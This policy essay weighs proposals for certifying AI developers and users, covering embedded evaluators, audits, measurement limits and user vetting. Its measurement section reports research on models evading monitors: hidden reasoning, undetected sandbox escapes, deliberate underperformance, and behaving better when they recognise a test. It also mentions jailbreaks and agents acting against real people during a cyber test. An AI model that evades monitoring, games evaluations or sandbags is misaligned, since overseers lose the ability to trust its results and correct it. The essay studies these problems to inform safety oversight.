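The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because revoking even one could expose several of a country's largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Developers might reasonably conclude that the commission would overlook less serious violations.

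Another objection is that the fear of being sued makes companies look for dangers that no standard lists, and Ball's proposal would remove part of that fear. Ball replies that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's calls. Juries also award very different sums for similar harms, and only about half of the money reaches the victims. Ball accepts that a legislature could limit the protection, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. That limit would be sensible, since the largest harms are the main reason to certify frontier developers. But Ball warns that fewer developers could volunteer for certification if the protection were weaker.

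Ball sees no current path to a global authority, and argues that private certifiers can work across borders more readily than governments. They could, but the protection from lawsuits offered as a reward for certification would apply only in the country that granted it. An American law would not stop victims in Kenya from suing in a Kenyan court, so each country would have to pass its own version.

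### Evaluators inside the companies

No legislature has enacted Ball's plan in full, but developers have started to give outside evaluators access without it. Until recently, evaluators often tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't cover how the company monitors the models it uses internally. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

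Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports.

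The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers can therefore tell how much of the evidence is secret, but they have to trust METR that it supports the conclusions.

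METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had less freedom earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which of their non-public information it could disclose.

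OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; and Transluce and Goodfire, which examine how models behave and what goes on inside them. The four assessors' terms differ considerably.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
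|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments and internal data | Employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve contact with most staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
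| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Publishes what it learns as the work goes on |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they know what an outsider has failed to ask. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's staff can publish what they learn in conversation only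 if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The restriction on Transluce is more worrying. The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is that dangerous behaviour can appear in models the public never sees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) reports that its staff will examine at least one such model but may publish results only about released ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and so have the information it needs to act, but outsiders will not be able to judge its response to problems in unreleased models.

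A delay before publication is easier to defend. OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software often give developers about 90 days for the same reason. Most importantly, the delay should have a fixed end.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) also rejects the Anthropic arrangement, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Staffing may become less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The ties are a real problem, though METR discloses them and has contradicted Anthropic in public. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss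 its government examiner.

None of these arrangements is certification in the strict sense. The assessors have no agreed standard for a safe developer, and they issue no certificate that customers could check for or that could be revoked. They are closer to investigators who test a company's claims about itself. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which will let readers compare the access different evaluators get.

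### A clearinghouse for auditors

OpenAI chose its own assessors and approves the individual Transluce staff who work inside the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit, rather than letting the developer choose. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, and developers that opted in would pay fees to support it.

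Having a clearinghouse assign auditors deals with lenient certifiers more directly than Ball's collective punishment does, because developers cannot shop for an auditor. But it loses some of the benefit Ball wants from competition, because a certifier that finds a cheaper and better way to test models gains customers only if the clearinghouse notices the improvement and sends them.

The clearinghouse has no equivalent of the liability shield, so it is less clear why a developer would volunteer, and one that expected a strict auditor could stay out. The proposal also relies on a federal body, and it acknowledges that such bodies have become less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Ball's commission would have the same weakness. Both plans are national, so they would probably face the same distrust abroad as the Hassabis plan.

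### What happened in factories

Researchers have studied voluntary certification for decades, mostly in manufacturing. Their main difficulty is that the companies that apply may already be better run.

Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and each year 2% of the careful companies and 6% of the careless ones have a serious accident. If 80 careful and 20 careless companies get a certificate without changing how they work, the certified group will have an accident rate of (80 × 2% + 20 × 6%)/100, or 2.8%, and the others will have a rate of 5.2%. The certificate will appear to cut accidents almost in half, although it prevented none.

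A buyer can still use such a certificate to find a careful supplier. But a government that made it compulsory would not reduce accidents, because careless companies would get the certificate and carry on as before.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tried to reduce this problem by matching companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so better management could still explain both the certificate and the growth.

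In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories over 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. Operational improvements did not explain the faster growth, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. These findings suggest that certification helped mainly by reassuring customers. Customers of AI companies also have a great deal of trouble learning about their suppliers.

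The results for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, are more relevant to AI because they concern harm to outsiders. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed more than 3,700 American industrial sites and found that adopting the standard improved compliance with government regulations. They tried to correct statistically for differences between sites that chose to adopt it and those that didn't. Philippe Barla (2007) found much less improvement in *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry*. Monthly data from 37 mills showed no reduction in suspended solids or the volume of waste water after certification.

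ISO 14001 helped the American sites comply with existing legal limits, which inspectors could enforce with fines. American frontier developers face few comparable limits on what their models may do, so there is less law for a management standard to help them follow.

Voluntary schemes with no penalties have done worse. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The White House Accord also has no penalties.

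### What would show that voluntary schemes are enough

A few years without a catastrophe would not show that voluntary certification works. Suppose five frontier developers operate under voluntary audits for five years and none causes a disaster. Even if the true risk were an appalling 11% per developer per year, the chance of seeing no disaster would be 0.89^25, or about 5%. Smaller accidents and near misses happen often enough to be worth counting, but only if developers have to report all of them, including the ones that look bad.

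A fairer test would first measure how well the auditors find problems. Developers could plant known flaws in a model or its monitoring system without telling the embedded auditors, then publish how many the auditors found. They could also assign auditors to divisions or training runs in random order, so that a difference in later incidents would not simply reflect which managers had volunteered. The numbers would be small, but the results would still be better than the evidence available now.

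Auditors also have to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. The most persuasive evidence that auditors have influence would be a developer postponing a profitable release because an outside evaluator objected, and then inviting the same evaluator back.

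Coverage also matters, because one developer that refuses audits can cause the harm that the others avoid. If all of the roughly 30 organisations able to train a frontier model, including those in China, accepted audits on similar terms, a compulsory global certificate would add little. So far only two companies have embedded evaluators. Both are American, and both accepted the evaluators after an alarming summer.

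The next evidence may come in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access. If OpenAI broadens access even after a harsh first report from Transluce, it will show that a developer can continue to cooperate voluntarily with an evaluator that criticizes it, which no accord or certificate has yet tested.

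## Whether a certifier can measure what it would certify

Embedded evaluators, government examiners and a global authority would all need tests that distinguish acceptable models or developers from unacceptable ones. How good the tests must be depends on whether the certifier is attesting that a company follows its safety procedure (a process certificate) or that a particular model is safe enough (an outcome certificate).

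Suppose the Toronto developer promises not to release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. A process certifier would check that the company ran the tests it had promised and that a responsible manager read the results before launch. An outcome certifier would have to find out whether the model gives that help. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers process, but the UN panel's plan for global certification requires outcomes, such as systems that stay under control and do not deceive.

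### Less for a monitor to see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. Its results are discouraging for outcome certifiers. The paper is about monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI system misbehaving. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the system's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. A certifier would depend on much the same evidence.

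*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had solved only those that would take 6 minutes at most. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

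In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% (0.36 × 0.45) of all its runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape.

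AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so these numbers don't describe the product customers use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. But a certifier that had approved this kind of monitor for earlier models would have been wrong to rely on it for Mythos. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected.

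### Tests that models outgrow

A test cannot rank models that all pass it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure the longest task, in human working time, that Astra can do without written reasoning. Astra scored so close to full marks that the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to 1 hour. If a licence set the limit at 30 minutes, a certifier could not tell from this result whether Astra exceeded it.

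Saturation, as evaluators call this, is especially bad for safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can understand its own situation and find ways around oversight. A model would need both abilities to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully, so a certifier could approve it on this point without knowing its goals. This is some of the best outcome evidence available, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests. The certifier then has to show that the model would not scheme even though it may be able to, or that safeguards would stop it.

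A model may also fail a test because the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A certifier that used the same prompts for every model would treat developers equally but measure some models badly.

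The same problem affects tests of safeguards. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but an examiner who stopped after an hour would have missed the universal jailbreak for the newer generation.

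Certifiers rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with specified tools. An AI certificate could similarly state how many hours a system resists an expert, which would be more honest than calling it "secure". But unlike a burglar who opens a single safe, someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use.

A capable model might also do badly on tests on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being caught. Because OpenAI asked for this behavior, the result doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do it unasked. Even so, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is now weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

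### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each closed-source family did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within months.

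A model may behave differently in a certifier's tests than it does elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. A certifier that allowed shortcuts in up to 10% of runs would pass Fable 5.2 with that line and fail it without. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

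In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's purpose moved them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line stated the test's purpose as well as its existence.

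*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

A certifier could correct for a bias of known size, for example by doubling the result if tests always halved the rate of bad behaviour. But nobody knows the size, or even the direction, of the bias for a new model. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

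*A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was the right decision for an adviser, but a licensing body would have to grant or refuse a licence even when it could not tell whether the model was aligned. The law that created the body would have to specify which.

### Four models in seven weeks

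Even a perfect test's results can go out of date, because the developer may later give the model new tools or further training, or loosen a filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It calls for findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

Developers also replace whole models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, the company would usually release two more models during a 30-day review, the maximum length proposed by its chief executive, Hassabis. Neon has already replaced Argon, another recent Gemini 4 model, in the Gemini app, as Constantin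 (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

The average number of models under review equals their arrival rate multiplied by the length of the review. For Google DeepMind, that is 4/49 models a day × 30 days, or 2.4 models at any time. The table extends this calculation to the roughly 30 organisations able to train a frontier model, using assumed release rates for the other developers.

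| Who submits models | Average number under review |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind alone | 2.4 |
| Five developers at Google DeepMind's pace | 12 |
| Google DeepMind, plus 29 developers releasing every 60 days | 17 |
| 30 developers at Google DeepMind's pace | 73 |

If each review occupied ten evaluators, 17 reviews would need 170 people and 73 would need about 730. AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Google DeepMind alone would release about 30 in one year at its autumn pace. AISI does broader research than a licensing review would require, so a body that did only reviews could handle more.

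Seven busy weeks are a poor guide to a whole year, and some releases would need only a short review. Neon, for example, scored one point above its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But a model can improve more on a particular skill than on the overall index, and Neon beat Carbon by five points on one test of visual reasoning at the same effort setting. An examiner would have to check the dangerous skills separately before deciding that a new model needed only a short review.

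Reviews can overlap, so the queue does not necessarily reduce the number of releases. But a flaw that examiners find in the first model may also be in the next two, which are already in the queue.

### What auditors can certify now

Longer audits lengthen the queue. If each audit took four months, Google DeepMind would have almost ten models under audit at once. Brundage and colleagues prefer to audit the company as a whole, partly because a developer runs many models and the public may see only the best-behaved ones. The co-authors include Bengio, Ball and Trager, who want different kinds of certifier, all of which would need good audits. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough costs.

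| Level | Length and cost | What the audit could still miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Hidden systems, any deliberate concealment, and skills that are hard to draw out | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sampled areas | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
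| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon after the paper came out in January 2026. The paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

A 30-day review could therefore provide AAL-1 at best. An auditor at that level could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful information about an outcome, but it is much weaker than a finding that the model is safe. At AAL-2, an auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure, which would support a process certificate. Auditing 30 developers a year at $1 million each would cost $30 million, which is very little for this industry.

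Following a procedure helps only if the procedure works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety plans against fixed criteria, one of which is evidence that the planned safeguards would be enough. One company got 0% on that criterion because its plan mentioned no such evidence. An auditor could confirm that this company had followed its plan exactly, and the buyer would still know little about the danger. Process certificates are still worth having because they catch carelessness and broken promises.

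The EU's code of practice already handles one measurement problem with a process rule, requiring developers to report on monitorability to the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A developer can comply by reporting a bad result, but the report at least gives the regulator early warning, and no one has to agree on a pass mark first.

### Aircraft and medicines

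Supporters of certification can reply that other regulators acted before the science was complete. The American government began certifying aircraft designs in the 1920s, decades before engineers properly understood metal fatigue. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how the drug works. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody lets aircraft makers or drug companies certify themselves.

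A certifier can assess an AI model without a theory that explains its behavior, just as a drug regulator can rely on a trial that shows what happens to patients. If a model completes *n* test tasks without one dangerous action, the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tasks, that limit is 1 in 1,000. But a model at that limit that handles 100 million tasks a day would act dangerously about 100,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both.

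Early aviation investigators could also learn from failures in a way that AI certifiers may not be able to. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. Their operators grounded the fleet, and investigators put a fuselage of the same design in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked. An AI developer may replace its model several times before an investigation ends, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from use after people have downloaded it.

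Cars provide a closer precedent for test awareness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by fitting instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Evaluators can similarly study real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This is good enough for harms that are common and reversible, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe because the useful data would come only after the damage was done.

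### Advances that would change the answer

One promising approach is to examine a model's internal activity and remove the effect of recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical probe of this activity could distinguish tests from real use in each of six models. In an experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

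Hua and colleagues knew what behaviour they had hidden in the model. A certifier would need the method to work on behaviour that somebody else had hidden, and to keep working on each new generation of models. The certifier would also need more access to the model than many outside evaluators now get.

A record of successful predictions would be even more persuasive. Before each release, evaluators could publish a forecast, such as one to three unauthorised actions per million tasks, and later compare it with records of real use. Frequent releases would help build this record. At its autumn pace, Google DeepMind would provide 20 forecasts to check in 35 weeks. If the forecasts held up for several developers, a certifier could state a predicted rate on a certificate and defend it. This method would not work for rare catastrophes, so an examiner would need to show that the model lacks the ability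 to cause them or that the safeguards would hold against it.

### Why a global body needs stronger proof

Chinese, American and international examiners face the same technical problems. A global authority would have some advantages, since it could pool scarce evaluators and learn from every developer's releases. But it would need stronger proof than a national regulator, because a government can search the offices of a domestic company it suspects of cheating but has to trust the authority's findings about a foreign one. Brundage and colleagues think that checking an agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4.

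Ambiguous results would also cause more trouble for a global authority than for a national one. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but Fable's score in peralice's test could be 7% or 34%. A national regulator could choose the more cautious number and defend the choice in court. Each government on a global authority's board would have a reason to prefer the number that helped its own developers. The authority could avoid some of these disputes by certifying only procedures and narrow test results, which is about as much as current methods support.

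Testing can also go wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was not ready to resume most evaluation work until about the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other evaluators could continue in the meantime. If AISI had been the world's only licensing body, every developer that needed those tests would have had to wait, or governments would have had to allow models to be released without them.

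## Whether users can be certified as well as developers

A body that certified only frontier developers would have about 30 applicants. The UN panel's plan would also certify AI "usage", and more than a billion people now use AI.

AI users fall into four groups. The first is deployers, such as a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications. The second is professionals in risky fields, such as doctors and structural engineers, who rely on AI for decisions that can injure someone. The third, a much smaller group, is people with access to dangerous capabilities, such as a model that will write a working attack on a power company's software for a security tester to try. The general public makes up the fourth.

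### How many people a certifier would have to check

The table compares the work involved, assuming that an examiner works 200 eight-hour days a year. The figure for developers is the earlier estimate of 17 models under review at once, with ten evaluators each. The number of access holders is based on a forecast in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic sells such tools, so the forecast may be too high. The numbers of professionals and deployers are guesses, meant only to show the rough scale.

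| Group | Assumed number | Assumed check | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 30 | Review of each model | 170 |
| Holders of access to dangerous capabilities | 300,000 | One day of vetting a year | 1,500 |
| Professionals in risky fields | 20 million | One-hour exam every five years | 2,500 |
| Organisations deploying AI in high-risk uses | 5 million | Two-day audit every three years | 17,000 |
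| General public | 1 billion | One-hour test every five years | 125,000 |

Testing the public would take more than 700 times as many staff as reviewing frontier models. That is an average of about 660 examiners per country across 190 countries, which is conceivable, since most countries already test their drivers. The bigger problem is that the test would achieve little. A fraudster could pass it as easily as anyone else, and anyone who took it at home could have a chatbot answer the questions.

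### Pilots, seafarers and drivers

Governments issue airline pilots' licences. According to its licensing guidance, ICAO issues no licences, and no other organisation issues an international one. ICAO's member states agree on minimum requirements for age, knowledge, experience, skill and medical fitness, which are in Annex 1 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation.

A licence that meets the minimum is valid worldwide, but only on aircraft registered in the country that issued or validated it. A Kenyan pilot who wants to fly a British-registered airliner needs the British authority to validate the Kenyan licence or issue a British one. Each country sets its own conditions for this and may require more training or new exams. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *How to validate your ICAO third country licence* calls validation a "short term expedient" for professional pilots.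 According to the Irish Aviation Authority, groups of countries with common licensing rules can agree to validate one another's licences automatically.

The STCW Convention, a 1978 treaty, governs the training and certification of seafarers. The IMO's member states agree on the standards, and each country issues its own certificates. The checks between countries are stricter than for pilots. For example, if a Filipino officer works on a ship registered in Panama, IMO's *Amendments to the Annex to the International Convention on Standards of Training*, adopted in 1995, require Panama to endorse the Philippine certificate before relying on it. Panama must first confirm that Philippine training and record-keeping meet the standard, if necessary by inspecting the schools. Its endorsement lasts at most five years, and no other country may treat it as proof that the officer is qualified.

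When a ship docks, port officials can check the crew's certificates. They can test the crew's competence only if there are clear grounds for doubt, such as a collision, and can detain the ship if it fails to correct a dangerous shortcoming. IMO's *Maritime Administrations* explains that each country also keeps a register of its certificates and confirms to other governments and shipping companies whether a certificate is genuine.

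Drivers face the lightest checks. Under the 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, each country tests its own drivers and accepts visitors' licences that follow the agreed format. An international driving permit is essentially a translation, valid only alongside the national licence. The issuer can be a motoring club, as in Luxembourg, according to its government's *International driving licence*. A country can bar a visitor who breaks its rules from using a foreign licence on its roads, and can notify the issuer. Fake permits are common enough that the UN Economic Commission for Europe set up a public list of authorised issuers.

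No international body issues the licences in any of these systems. The nearest exception is probably motor racing, whose international federation, the FIA, issues the "Super Licence" that Formula One drivers need. But the FIA is a private body licensing a few dozen people, and its licence works because it controls who may enter the races.

These systems also change slowly. IMO's members ordered a review of the STCW Convention in April 2022, found more than 400 gaps, and expect to finish in 2029 or 2030, according to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*. An international minimum for AI users should therefore cover requirements that change slowly, such as proof of identity and account security, and leave out skill with any particular model.

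### Why licensing software engineers stalled

Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998. In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) describes what followed as a bleak precedent for AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing as "premature" and doubted that it would make software better or more reliable. The national council of engineering examiners introduced an exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Hadley thinks low interest outside Texas, broad exemptions within it and weak enforcement contributed.

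The association had a point, because an exam requires agreement on what a competent person knows, and Hadley notes that data scientists are still defining their field. AI developers also have no equivalent of a patient, whose interests a doctor puts first, and harm can seldom be traced to one person on a team. But even a good exam would probably have failed in Texas, because so many people could keep writing software without taking it.

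There is still a case for licensing some of these people. Almost one in four American jobs requires a licence. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, whom Hadley quotes, finds it odd that governments license many professions but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggests starting with developers of riskier tools, such as facial recognition for the police. Starting with the riskiest work makes sense for users too, especially if someone can enforce the rule by withholding the tool from people without a licence.

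### Companies that vet their own customers

AI companies already vet some of their users. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to find flaws in software before attackers do. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

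Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and is open to a wider range of applicants. An organisation applies once, and its administrators decide which employees get access. According to Anthropic, the applicant must provide details for verification, describe its security work and attest that it has the required security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the "Defense" level.

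OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI may still refuse them. Successful applicants get Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which generally only organisations can get, adds specialised models and covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. The most capable of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval and went at first to a small number of customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI also vets organisations for some biology work.

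These programmes show that it is possible to vet thousands of users of dangerous capabilities. But the company writes the rules, judges the applicants and sells them the product. That gives it a reason to approve too many applicants, although it would also suffer if a customer used its model in a major attack.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against "centrally" deciding "who gets to defend themselves" and for clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. This is a reasonable objection to a global licensing office. But OpenAI's current criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

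Separate vetting by each company also gives a malicious applicant several chances to be approved. If each of five companies wrongly approves 2% of such applicants, and their mistakes are independent, someone who applies to all five has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of being approved by at least one. A shared list of refusals would reduce that chance, but one company's mistake could then shut an honest researcher out everywhere. Anyone on the list would need a quick way to appeal to someone outside the companies.

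### Privacy and free expression

Checking identities lets a company link people's names to everything they ask a model. Logs of these requests would also be worth stealing, since a security tester's requests may describe a hospital's unrepaired flaws. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

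A separate verifier could reduce the risk by checking the applicant's documents and telling the developer only that the account belongs to an approved person. A seafarers' register similarly confirms a certificate's status without revealing the exam paper. The developer would still need to monitor requests for signs of misuse, so users would lose some privacy, a loss that is justified for access to a hacking tool but not for help with a letter.

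The free-expression objection is even stronger for the general public. People use chatbots to look things up and to write, and a government that licensed those activities could refuse licences to its critics. Requiring a licence only for dangerous capabilities avoids most of this problem. But some security researchers publish flaws that embarrass governments, so even a narrow licence would need written criteria and a right of appeal to a court.

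### Poorer countries

Vetting has favoured rich countries so far. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its biology research model, in April for American business customers only, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until September. OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised support for cyber defenders also starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. A water company in Malawi may need the help more than one in Ohio, but it is less likely to have the staff to complete an application.

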